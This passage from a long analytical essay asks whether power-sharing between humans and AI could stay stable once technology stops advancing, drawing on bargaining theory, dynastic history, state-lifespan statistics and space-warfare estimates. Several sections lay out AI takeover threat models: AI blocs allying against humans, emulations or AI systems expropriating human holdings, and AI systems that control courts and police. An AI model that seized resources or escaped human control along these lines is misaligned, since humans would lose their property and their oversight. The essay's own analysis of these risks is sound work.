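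Switching partners may also bring losses, because allies build shared factories, merge their armies and learn to trust each other's software. When two parties combine against the third, the most they can gain is what the third party holds. If each suffers a one-off loss by switching, a division is safe when their combined losses exceed the value of the largest share. At δ = 0.9, an equal split is safe if each party would lose more than about 1.7 by switching, while a division of half each between two partners is safe only if each would lose more than 2.5. Switching losses therefore favour equal shares, unlike repeated dealings. Larger losses are needed to deter more patient parties, because a better share is worth more to them. Two AI blocs built on similar software might also find it easier to work with each other than with humans, and humans would then be the party most often left out.

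### Which causes survive

Maturity and better monitoring affect the causes differently.

| Cause | At technological maturity | With better monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Secret inventions | Disappear | No longer relevant |
| Hidden forces, plans and resolve | Persist, though long experience helps | Forces become easier to see, but resolve may stay hidden |
| First-strike advantage | Depends on the final weapons | Shrinks if warning comes early enough |
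| Indivisible stakes | Persist without turn-taking or enforcement | Changes little |
| Concessions that shift power | Matter less if the division already satisfies everyone | Changes little |
| Accidents | Persist at a low rate | Become rarer |
| Costly deterrence | Persists if arms remain expensive | Shrinks if it allows both sides to disarm |
| Changing coalitions | Persist if no party outweighs the other two | Changes little |

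The end of invention removes only one of these causes of conflict, secret inventions. Of the others, costly deterrence and changing coalitions most weaken the argument for eventual stability, because perfect information would not remove either of them. But both depend on conditions that may not hold. Costly deterrence causes conflict only if the arms burden is heavy and at least one side is willing to gamble on war. Coalitions keep changing indefinitely only if three or more parties are roughly balanced in power and can overturn any rule.

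Monitoring can also do harm. An inspector who counts missiles may learn where they are, which makes a surprise attack easier. Japan faced a similar problem in 1904, when it could not prove its strength without giving away its plans. Humans and AI systems would therefore need ways to show how many weapons they had without making those weapons easier to destroy.

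## Political stability in societies with little technological change

If invention is the main thing that disrupts political arrangements, those arrangements should have lasted unusually long in societies that invented little. Tokugawa Japan, pharaonic Egypt and imperial China all have a reputation for changing slowly. Parts of their political orders lasted for centuries or even millennia, but other parts broke down repeatedly.

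### Tokugawa Japan

The warlord Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. Fifteen shoguns from his family governed Japan until the regime fell in 1868, while the emperors in Kyoto kept their title but had almost no power. Under the shogun, roughly 260 lords ran domains with their own taxes and soldiers. After the shogunate crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries.

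From 1635, the shogunate required lords to spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and to leave their wives and heirs there permanently. In bargaining theory terms, the hostages made a lord's promise of obedience believable, and the cost of travel and a second household left him less to spend on soldiers.

Firearms control also helped to keep the peace. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before the Tokugawa, ordered peasants to hand in their weapons. The Tokugawa then licensed the leading gunsmiths and became their main customer. Japan stopped competing to improve guns, and its soldiers still relied on matchlocks in the 1850s. But it did not give up guns altogether, as a popular story claims. Lords kept their arsenals, and many farmers kept guns to drive wild boar off their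 crops. The policy fits Sandberg's finding that restrictions work better when one body decides and enforces them. It also helped that the country had no foreign wars and that the shogunate limited contact with Europeans to a few Dutch traders at Nagasaki.

Technology outside weaponry kept improving. Better seeds and fertilisers helped the population grow from perhaps 15 million in 1600 to about 30 million in the early eighteenth century, and it changed little after that. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient under general anaesthesia, about forty years before surgeons in the West did.

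In Tokugawa Japan, the domains, the legal ranks and the ruling family lasted, but the distribution of wealth changed. Samurai lived on stipends fixed in rice, while merchants, who officially ranked below them, grew rich and lent money to the lords. The samurai kept their formal privileges as their economic position gradually declined.

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed four American warships, two of them steamers, into Edo Bay, and he returned the next year with a larger fleet. The shogunate had controlled weapons inside Japan but could not control weapons research abroad, and it was unable to resist. It signed treaties that opened Japanese ports, which badly damaged its authority at home. Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought modern Western weapons, and in 1866 Chōshū defeated a larger army sent by the shogunate. Famine and debt had already weakened the regime, so foreign pressure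 was not the only cause of its fall, but it had survived for 250 years and collapsed within fifteen years of Perry's arrival.

### Pharaonic Egypt

Egypt's first kings united the Nile valley around 3100 BC, and pharaohs ruled until Alexander the Great conquered the country in 332 BC. Central rule broke down and rival rulers divided the country during three "intermediate periods", which on a conventional chronology take up about 630 of those 2,770 years, or nearly a quarter.

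The ideology was very durable. Egyptians continued to treat the king as the link between the gods and the people, to use the same script, and to worship many of the same gods. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace the traditional gods with the sun's disc, but his successors soon restored them. Persian, Greek and Roman conquerors later had themselves portrayed as pharaohs.

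Ancient Egypt's dynasties and capitals changed, and control of land moved between the crown, provincial governors and the temples. Its borders moved too. In *Cliopatria*, a database of historical states and their territory, Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025) put the Old Kingdom at about 90,000 square kilometres and the New Kingdom at about 720,000 at its height. They warn that Egypt's borders may look stable for hundreds of years at a time only because few records survive.

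New technology seems to have had little to do with most of the breakdowns. Before the first, around 2180 BC, provincial governors had been gaining power at the king's expense, and low Nile floods may have made matters worse. In the second, the Hyksos, rulers of western Asian origin, took control of the north. The horse-drawn chariot reached Egypt around the same time, but historians disagree about whether it helped the Hyksos. In the third, the high priests of the god Amun governed the south while kings ruled from the north, and the country later split further.

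Egyptian technology did change, as bronze replaced copper and New Kingdom farmers began to use the shaduf, a pole with a counterweight for lifting water. But agriculture depended on the annual flood throughout, so Egypt is probably the best test of the three. It counts against the premise that relative power shifts mainly because capabilities grow, since governors and priests gained power relative to the king without inventing anything.

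Each time the state broke down, somebody eventually rebuilt one much like it. Ideology may explain part of this, because ambitious rulers had a familiar model to copy. Geography probably mattered too. Nearly everyone lived along one navigable river with desert on both sides, so a ruler who controlled the river could control the country.

### Imperial China

The state of Qin unified China in 221 BC, and the last emperor abdicated in 1912. The Qin dynasty lasted only fifteen years. After its successor, the Han, fell in AD 220, rival states divided China for most of the next 370 years. Later dynasties ruled for longer, but none came close to spanning the whole period from 221 BC to 1912.

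The idea that China should have one emperor survived the collapse of one dynasty after another. So did government through appointed officials, whom the state chose partly by written examination from around AD 600 until 1905. Under the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven, a dynasty ruled because Heaven approved of it and could lose that approval by ruling badly. A successful rebel could therefore claim the throne without rejecting the system. In 1368 Zhu Yuanzhang, born into a poor farming family, founded the Ming dynasty and rebuilt a government of emperor, officials and taxpaying farmers.

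Individual emperors were much less secure. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that their reigns from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. A reign therefore had about a 7% chance of ending each year, however long it had lasted. Control of land was also unstable. The Tang dynasty allotted farmland to households and took much of it back when the holder died, but this system broke down in the eighth century and private estates spread. Borders changed too. Bennett and colleagues put the territory of the Ming at about 4.9 million square kilometres in 1450 and that of the Qing, the last dynasty, at 12.5 million in 1810.

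Technology changed considerably in imperial China. Chinese inventors developed printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass, and new crops helped the population grow from about 60 million in AD 2 to over 400 million by 1850. The pace of invention had no clear link to how long a dynasty lasted. The Song, one of the most inventive, survived for 319 years, although it lost the north of the country in 1127, while the Sui lasted only 37.

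An arrangement between humans and AI could persist while the individuals in charge change, much as Chinese farmers kept paying taxes to officials under one dynasty after another. The closest Chinese parallel may be the Qing dynasty, under which the Manchus, a small conquering minority with legal privileges, ruled a Han Chinese majority for 268 years. By the 1860s, Han officials commanded the armies that kept the dynasty in power, so the balance of power between the two groups had shifted long before the formal arrangement ended.

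### Population growth and rival elites

The historian Peter Turchin and his coauthor Sergey Nefedov offer an explanation of recurrent breakdown in their book *Secular Cycles* (2009) that doesn't depend on new technology. "Secular" here means lasting a century or more. They build on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions, and their mechanism runs roughly as follows:

1. After a period of peace, the population grows until farmland becomes scarce. Rents rise and wages fall.
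2. Landowners benefit, so the elite becomes larger and richer.
3. There are soon more members of the elite than there are good positions for them, and they divide into rival factions.
4. The state spends more on its army and on jobs for the elite, while poorer farmers can pay less tax. It runs out of money.
5. Revolt and civil war follow. Population falls, and fighting and poverty thin out the elite until a new period of peace can begin.

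The number of people who expect elite positions can outgrow the supply quite quickly. Suppose a kingdom has 1,000 government posts and 1,200 men who expect one. If the number of posts stays the same and the number of these men grows by 1% a year, there will be about 4,800 men expecting posts after 140 years, and 3,800 will be disappointed. Some may turn against the state. Hong Xiuquan, who failed China's civil service examinations several times, later led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, in which perhaps 20 million or more people died.

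The book covers eight cycles of roughly two to three centuries each in England, France, Rome and Russia. Its evidence includes wages, grain prices and the size of the nobility. The English case shows why recovery can be slow. From 1348, the Black Death killed a large part of the population, leaving land plentiful and labour scarce. But the nobility shrank more slowly than the peasantry that supported it, and nobles kept fighting each other until the late fifteenth century.

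Slow technological change strengthens this mechanism, because better farming is one of the few things that relieve pressure on land. The theory therefore suggests that a society could be less stable because it invents so little.

There is less evidence than the number of publications suggests. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, review the mathematical study of history that Turchin founded. Of the 35 works they found on the wider theory of population and elite competition, 16 apply it to cases and only two were designed to test it. One of those tests concerns industrialised societies and the other a forecast for 2010 to 2020, so neither covers the farming societies in *Secular Cycles*. They found another six quantitative studies of the cycles themselves, but no work since 2020 that is mainly about them.

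Some critics cited in the same review doubt that researchers can measure the main variables consistently, and others argue that coincidence limits the search for regularities. The Egyptologist John Baines warns that comparison can obscure as much as it reveals when it ignores local context. Much of the research also relies on one database, Seshat. A 2019 *Nature* study based on it reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. The journal retracted the study in 2021, after other researchers showed that it had counted missing data as evidence that such beliefs were absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result. Missing records could cause similar errors in claims about ancient elites.

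Population growth and elite rivalry can probably cause a state to collapse without technological change. It is harder to establish that such collapses follow a regular cycle, partly because a historian who knows when a state collapsed has some freedom to choose when the preceding crisis began.

### How long states last

Case studies can't show how typical these breakdowns were. Statistical studies instead estimate the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a state ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the chance of lasting at least t years is

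e^(−ht).

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that their risk of collapse did not rise or fall with age. They lasted about 220 years on average, which implies about a 0.45% chance of collapse each year and a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

If the hazard rate varies, the total hazard up to year t replaces ht in the formula. The table compares three made-up hazard patterns that all give a state the same chance of surviving its first 200 years.

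| Hazard rate per year | Lasts 200 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5% | 37% | 0.7% | 2 in 10^22 |
| Rises from 0.2% to 0.8% over 200 years, then stays constant | 37% | 0.06% | 3 in 10^35 |
| Falls with age t, as 1/(t + 116) | 37% | 10% | 1.1% |

Over long periods, whether the hazard rate keeps falling matters far more than its starting level. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes the view that human projects "age" in reverse, so that those that have lasted longest are the most likely to continue. The world government MacAskill describes, which uses each period in power to secure a longer one, also requires a falling hazard rate.

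Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern appeared in two databases, one with 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and the other with 291. It remained when they excluded dynasties. Kemp also cites evidence that the early farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed.

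A rising hazard rate is stronger evidence of ageing than it may seem, because differences between states make the average risk fall over time. Suppose half of all states have a constant risk of 1% a year and the other half 0.2%. The average risk starts at 0.6% but falls to about 0.33% after 200 years, because most of the fragile states have gone, even though no state has become safer. For the average to rise instead, many individual states must have become more fragile, unless the data are misleading.

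The data could mislead because they exclude some states. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), which documents the larger database, includes only states whose institutions could work without a charismatic ruler. This excludes regimes that fell apart when their founder died, so new states may look safer than they were. That might explain a low risk in the first few decades, but it can't easily explain a rise lasting two centuries. Kemp also left out 30 polities with doubtful dates or status, including Venice and Elam (in what is now Iran). Both lasted more than a thousand years, so leaving them out could hide a falling risk among the oldest states.

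How long a state lasted also depends on what counts as its end. The database counts a coup that changed China's ruling family, Rome's change from republic to empire, and the total collapse of a government as ends. Chi Xu, another of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. This limit depends partly on treating the Han as two dynasties, since it lasted about four centuries if one ignores the usurper who interrupted it.

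More recent work has not settled whether states become more likely to end as they age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average, and found their lifetimes consistent with a constant hazard rate. Ciliberti notes that passing the statistical test doesn't prove the rate was constant. The test was also too lenient, because the fitted curve took its average from the same data. The sample counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but every Chinese dynasty separately. Scheffer and colleagues provide better evidence, which suggests that the risk rises over the first two centuries. The disagreement matters little for very long periods, since neither study found that old states become safer.

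Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) propose in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* that decline comes from within. In their model, the burden of administration grows exponentially until it outweighs the drive to expand, and territory then shrinks. The curve fits fourteen empires well, but the sample includes only empires already known to have risen and fallen, and the data leave out some abrupt changes, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. The measure of the burden also varies by case, from the number of colonial officials for Britain to the square root of economic output for Nazi Germany. The paper shows that one flexible curve can describe many declines, which is weak evidence that large states must decline.

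Bennett and colleagues' data on nearly 700 large polities from 3400 BC to AD 2024 allow a rough check on how much technological change affects political stability. The biggest polities became much larger after 500 BC, but polities did not last any longer than before, and most survived for a few centuries at most. If invention were the main cause of political breakdown, ancient states should have lasted noticeably longer than later ones, because technology changed more slowly in the ancient world. The comparison is crude, since the database doesn't measure the pace of invention and some modern states still exist, so their full lifespans are unknown.

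### What carries over to technological maturity

The clearest reason to expect more stability at technological maturity is that these societies were still far from the limits of possible technology. Japan fell behind because other countries kept improving their ships and guns. No outsider could overtake a mature civilisation technologically, although an outsider with many more ships could still defeat it.

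A singleton would have no outside rivals, which might remove a large share of the danger. In the computer simulation in James Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, stronger neighbours annexed about 70% of the states and internal crises destroyed the rest. If the same proportions held for Arbesman's empires, removing the neighbours would lower the hazard rate from about 0.45% to 0.14% a year and raise the average lifetime from 220 years to about 730. The chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be only about one in a million. Large states in the simulation were harder to invade, but all the largest empires eventually collapsed from within. Bennett built elite competition into the model, so these collapses show what the theory implies but don't confirm it.

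Whether internal crises would continue depends partly on population growth. A mature civilisation could stop its human population from growing, but AI systems can copy themselves much faster than people have children. The elite mechanism may not need population growth, because top positions are limited and more agents could come to want them. Unlike past emperors, a mature government could perhaps design AI officials without personal ambition.

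Mortal rulers were another weakness, and AI might remove the problem of ageing and succession. This might add only modest stability where institutions already outlast individuals. Chinese emperors faced a 7% risk of losing the throne each year, through death or otherwise, but some dynasties lasted nearly 300 years. Bad harvests would also matter less to a civilisation that could grow food without depending on rain or floods. Ancient governments also knew much less about how institutions fail.

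The studies probably overstate the average lifetime of societies, because short-lived ones are less likely to have left written records or to appear in a database. People remember Egypt and China partly because they lasted. The historical record is also very short compared with how long a future arrangement might need to last. The longest-lived polities in Ciliberti's sample survived for about 2,000 years, and an arrangement that lasted a million years would have to survive 500 times as long.

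These societies may differ most from a future with advanced AI in their reliance on human labour, the loss of which worries Kulveit and his coauthors. Pharaohs, shoguns and emperors all lived off the work of farmers, so a farmers' revolt could ruin a government. AI systems that supplied all their own labour might rule longer than any dynasty because the people under them had no way to threaten their rule.

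## The gap between human and AI capabilities at technological maturity

AI systems may remain far ahead of humans even when both sides have the best designs available to them. How much leverage humans keep depends on how large that lead is and which capabilities it covers.

### Three measures that can disagree

The capability gap can mean a gap in task performance, which is how well, fast and cheaply each side does a given piece of work. It can also mean a gap in resources, which is the share of all land, energy, machines and computing that each side controls. Or it can mean the difference in each side's chance of winning a conflict and in what it would have left afterwards. Bargaining theory mostly uses this third meaning.

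Hanson's hypothetical economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains, shows how far measures of the gap can diverge. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he describes ems that typically think 1,000 times as fast as people and do all the work. Humans have to retire, but collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. Caplan points out in Econlib (2016) that ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy. The ems would be far ahead of humans on tasks but far behind on resources. In a conflict, whoever ran the power stations and the police would presumably have the advantage.

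A side that leads in tasks can also have less power than its lead suggests. *Superintelligence 8* mentions a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. For example, an AI general might plan a campaign in a minute instead of a month, but its trucks would not drive any faster.

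The measures also respond differently as a gap grows. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of resources, and the AI share rises from 99% to 99.99%. The AI side's resources go from 99 times those of humans to about 10,000 times. Yet the human chance of winning falls by less than one percentage point, because it was only 1% to begin with.

### Why biology has a lower ceiling

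The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's resting energy use, according to IFLScience's *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*. How much computing it does is uncertain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, its energy budget, its internal communication, and the parts of it that computers can already imitate. He thinks 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. A scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted by IFLScience, puts the brain's own rate at the equivalent of 10^18 operations a second.

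The difference affects how far machines could improve on the brain's energy use. Suppose each operation requires erasing a thousand bits. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would then let a machine doing 10^15 operations a second run on about 3 milliwatts, some 7,000 times less than the brain uses. A machine doing 10^18 operations a second would need at least 3 watts or so, about seven times less than the brain.

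The case that humans have a lower ceiling than AI is stronger for speed. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* notes that nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while computers can send them at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast. If a signal has to cross the whole system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, while a computer could be about 1,500 kilometres across.

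A computer can't maximize both size and speed. One that worked as a single unit with delays a thousand times shorter could be at most 1.5 kilometres across, which is still plenty of room. Brains are also badly suited to tasks that require many sequential steps. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* suggests that evolution would not have found an image-processing method that needed far fewer total operations but required a thousand of them in sequence, because neurons are too slow.

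Human brains today may be well below the limit of what biology allows. Another commenter on the same post argues that humans are the least intelligent species that could still accumulate technology, so their abilities are weak evidence of that limit. A spherical brain 60 centimetres across would have a volume of about 113 litres, around 80 times that of a human brain. Genetic engineering might therefore narrow the gap considerably, but it couldn't make nerves carry signals anywhere near the speed of light.

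### Work, ownership and what effort is for

Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that at the limit of technology, biological human labour will be wildly uncompetitive for almost every kind of work. He points out that even if everyone still wants human priests or poets, as some people hope, the customers will need money to pay them. He thinks keeping human labour important to the economy in the long run would require massive constraints on competition.

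Carlsmith thinks human values may not lose as well. He separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work while human values directed it. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that values and labour separate so neatly, but the distinction is useful here because it allows for humans to be incompetent at every task and still be the stronger party, provided the AI systems reliably worked for them.

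Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models what would happen to wages. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, a worker is worth the computing power that it would take to replace them. Total output is then

A × (computing power + the computing power that human work saves),

where A is the output from one unit of computing power, leaving aside work that remains exclusively human. Wages stay above zero, but their share of output falls towards zero. If 8 billion people each do work that takes 10^18 operations a second to replace, they contribute the equivalent of 8 × 10^27. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could reach 10^54 in the long run, which would make the human contribution about one part in 10^26.

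Restrepo explains why comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain by specialising, wouldn't reserve essential jobs for people. If AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries, energy production would keep growing while deliveries stayed the same. Deliveries would then hold back the whole economy until AI took them on too. People might keep work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but only at wages too low to make automation worthwhile.

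Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI. That may be too optimistic for technological maturity, because his model doesn't include the land and energy needed to keep a worker alive. A person who eats 2,700 calories a day uses about 130 watts. If a machine could do the same work on 3 milliwatts, it would use about 1/45,000 as much energy. People replaced by such machines would have to live on what they owned or what others gave them.

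Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers what human effort would still be for if everything else had gone well. It distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which AI takes over people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even working on oneself becomes pointless. For example, tiny machines could keep a sleeping body fit, and brain editing could replace study. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could deal with the loss of jobs, but he finds deep redundancy a much harder problem.

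Part of Bostrom's answer is artificial purpose. Golfers choose an arbitrary goal, getting a ball into a hole, and a rule that they must use a club, so asking a machine to place the ball there would defeat the point. Other purposes come from what people want of one another. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he imagines someone who wants a friend to be happy, and whose friend wants them to do something without help, so a machine can't do it for them. The Independent gives the example of a child's drawing for its parents. Bostrom also expects "quiet" values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to matter more once urgent needs no longer take up people's attention.

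It is less clear whether such lives would be meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to produce something of value, which people in this world could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Matthew Hammerton, reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against competing theories.

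Most of these purposes would give humans no bargaining power, because they matter only to other humans. But if AI systems wanted humans to do certain things personally, as parents want a drawing from their own child, humans would have something to sell that no machine could supply. Its price would depend entirely on AI tastes.

### How the gap could freeze, widen or close

The gap in task performance stops changing if AI designs stop improving and humans either keep their present brains or reach a biological limit. The gap in resources can keep changing after that, unless both sides grow at the same rate, agree on fixed shares or expand in separate directions. The stronger side could also use force to keep the gap fixed. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could, using few of its resources, watch everyone else closely enough to stop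 them building dangerous weapons, founding a rival institution or settling space outside its control. An AI party with that much power could also forbid humans to upgrade themselves.

If AI systems keep accumulating resources after the last important design, the gap widens. Using a 2023 estimate, Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about 10^21 operations a second, so reaching 10^54 would take about 110 doublings. Later AI systems would be no better at any task than the first mature one, but there would be vastly more of them. Their numbers would have little effect on the outcome of a conflict if humans already had no realistic chance of winning, but could matter a great deal if the two sides began roughly equal.

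The gap closes if humans enhance their brains enough or move into computers. The second option, whole-brain emulation, would use software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Emulated people would no longer depend on slow nerves, and they could copy themselves or restore an earlier version of themselves. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences* also mentions research on merging separate minds.

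Emulation might not close the gap completely. A copied brain would keep an organisation that evolved for slow cells, while an AI designed for the hardware might do the same work in far fewer steps. To catch up, emulated people might have to redesign themselves until little of the original mind remained. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* argues that any humans who lived to see such a world would want to change anyway.

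Emulation can make it hard to say whether the human party is still the same party. Suppose a constitution gives humans half of all votes, and 8 billion biological people share them equally. One woman has herself emulated and makes 10 billion copies. If the copies count as human, they control the human half, and the constitution can remain in force forever without protecting the people who negotiated it. If they don't count, anyone who chooses emulation loses their vote, and the humans who keep theirs remain far less capable than AI.

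Human origins wouldn't guarantee that enhanced or emulated humans share the interests of unmodified ones. Caplan expects human-like emulations to develop a radically separate identity within a few of their own generations, which could lead to violence against biological humans. Emulation might then create a third party instead of strengthening the human side. Stability seems to depend mainly on whether enhanced or emulated humans would still defend unmodified ones, and their ancestry is only weak evidence that they would.

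### A century for humans, 100,000 years for AI

An AI system that runs at 1,000 times human speed can do as much thinking in a century as a person could in 100,000 years. An arrangement that looks stable to humans may therefore have to survive a great deal of reconsideration by the AI. The empires Arbesman studied lasted about 220 years on average, and the system could do that many years of human thinking in about 80 days.

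The table assumes that the AI side has a constant chance of ending the arrangement in each year of its own thinking time.

| Risk per AI year | Lasts 1 human year | Lasts 10 human years | Lasts 100 human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45%, as for Arbesman's empires | 1% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

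Caplan uses this kind of reasoning against Hanson in a later exchange on Econlib. He argues that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance per human year would be about 40%. His figure implies about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year, and the risk would be about 18% a year or 87% a decade. Hanson replies that he offered humans only "a reasonable hope" of surviving as retirees. He expects the age of ems to last only a year or two and says he can predict little about what would follow.

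In his calculation, Caplan treats every generation as an independent risk. That is probably too pessimistic, because if one generation leaves humans alone for good reasons, the next may do so for the same reasons. The argument also depends on AI minds being like human ones. Caplan expects humans to stay in charge of politics and business if AI systems are psychologically more like robots.

Some risks would not rise with thinking speed. A factory takes time to build and a missile takes time to arrive, however fast their designers think. Faster thinking would tend to raise the yearly risk from changes of mind or political rivalry among AI systems, but the risk from failing machinery would mostly depend on how much calendar time passes.

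Speed could also make promises about the future less effective. Suppose an AI party discounts benefits by 1% for each year of its own thinking time. A benefit one human year away would then be worth less than 1/20,000 of the same benefit now. In the earlier example of two sides taking turns at something they couldn't divide, each had to value the next turn at two-thirds or more of the present one. This AI party would do so only if turns lasted no longer than about two weeks. Negotiation would also be awkward, because a month of debate in a human parliament would correspond to 83 years of AI thought. Humans would probably need fast representatives, such as AI systems or emulated people, and would have to trust them.

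### Whether a large frozen gap is enough

There is a good case that a large, fixed gap between human and AI capabilities would bring peace. Neither side would fear a worse deal later, because their relative power would stay constant, and AIs that were far ahead could deter humans with few resources. If the AIs were also united, shifting alliances would matter less.

Peace of this kind can hold even if humans could not enforce the terms. Suppose humans hold resources worth 100 units. If the AI side would lose 150 units in damage, effort and lost trade by taking them, humans are safe even if the AI side is purely selfish. If it would lose only 5, it gives up 95 units by leaving humans alone. This comparison depends on how much humans have and how much the AI side would lose by taking it, not on the AI side's total wealth.

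At technological maturity, if AI were far more capable than humans in a conflict, the AI side could lose very little by taking what humans hold. Humans would have little labour to withhold, and the AI side might be able to prevent most of the damage humans could attempt. The arrangement would then last only while the AI side wished it to. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and here those decisions would be the AI side's.

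Such an arrangement could still last for a very long time. An AI party that permanently wanted humans to keep their share would protect it better than a balance of power that broke down every few centuries. But humans could do nothing if the AI's wishes changed. Under a more equal balance, a side that lost some power could resist before it lost the rest, whereas humans who held their share only by permission might lose all of it the first time something went wrong.

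Shared institutions might give humans some protection that doesn't depend on goodwill. Hanson suggests that ems may be reluctant to expropriate humans if both rely on the same legal, financial and political systems. His ems also have to retire to slower speeds after perhaps a century of their own time, so even the fastest workers have reason to want secure property for those who no longer work. But this incentive protects humans only if the AI side can't easily make an exception for them. European settlers in North America, for example, maintained secure property rights among themselves while taking land from Indigenous nations.

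Caplan compares humans who own an AI economy to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars themselves. The comparison works as long as somebody enforces the owners' rights. Shareholders can rely on courts and police that the company's workers don't control, but AI systems might staff the courts and the police as well as the factories. Human ownership would then be secure only if those systems continued to act on human values, whatever the gap in task performance.

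## Attack and defence once weapons stop improving

A weaker party doesn't need a stronger one's goodwill if its property would cost more to take than it is worth. Defence-dominance is a condition in which holding something costs much less than taking it. Suppose humans own resources worth 100 units and spend 5 of them on defence, and an attacker has to spend 30 times as much as the defender to win. Conquest then costs 150 units and gains at most 100. An AI side that wants only resources would leave humans alone, whether it owned 1,000 units or a billion. In general, conquest doesn't pay if

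k × s > 1,

where s is the fraction of its wealth that the defender spends on defence, and k is how many units the attacker must spend to overcome each unit of that defence. The attacker's wealth doesn't appear in the condition. It matters only if the attacker wants something other than profit, since a side with a billion units could easily afford to lose 50 to be rid of humans.

A high value of k would also make deterrence cheap. If k were 1,000, humans would need to spend only a little over 0.1% of their wealth on it, far too little to make an armed peace worse than a war.

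Technological maturity doesn't guarantee a high k. It gives everyone the best weapons and defences that physics allows, but the weapons might be better than the defences. MacAskill's essay for Forethought notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until new weapons overcame it. Maturity would end this cycle, but possibly at a point that favours attackers. The balance also depends on where the fighting happens. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* notes that mountains favour defenders and open terrain favours attackers. A distant star system could therefore be safe from the same mature weapons that endanger a crowded planet.

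MacAskill suggests that settling space might make defence-dominance permanent. If star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever first holds one can keep it indefinitely, even against a much stronger neighbour. Owners could still trade star systems or give them away, but the first division of territory would have a lasting influence on who held power. Defence would have to remain easy on the way to maturity as well as afterwards, because one period of easy conquest could leave a single owner with everything.

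### A war between two mature galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is about 2.5 million light years away. Each galaxy belongs to a different civilisation, which uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent. The two are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, concludes that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than its attacker.

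#### Lasers

The attackers could surround their stars with solar collectors and use the energy to power lasers. The defenders would get no warning, because the first light to reach them would be the attack itself. Millidge supposes that all the lasers together could deliver 10^35 watts to one small region. Blowing Earth apart completely takes about 10^32 joules, so the time required is

10^32 J ÷ 10^35 W = 10^-3 s,

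or about a millisecond. Millidge gives 10 microseconds. In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Rob Wiblin gives "a few microseconds", although the figures he quotes also imply a millisecond. The mistake doesn't affect the argument.

The size of the mirrors is a more serious matter. Light spreads as it travels, so a beam from a mirror of diameter D makes a spot with a radius of about

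r = 1.22λL/D,

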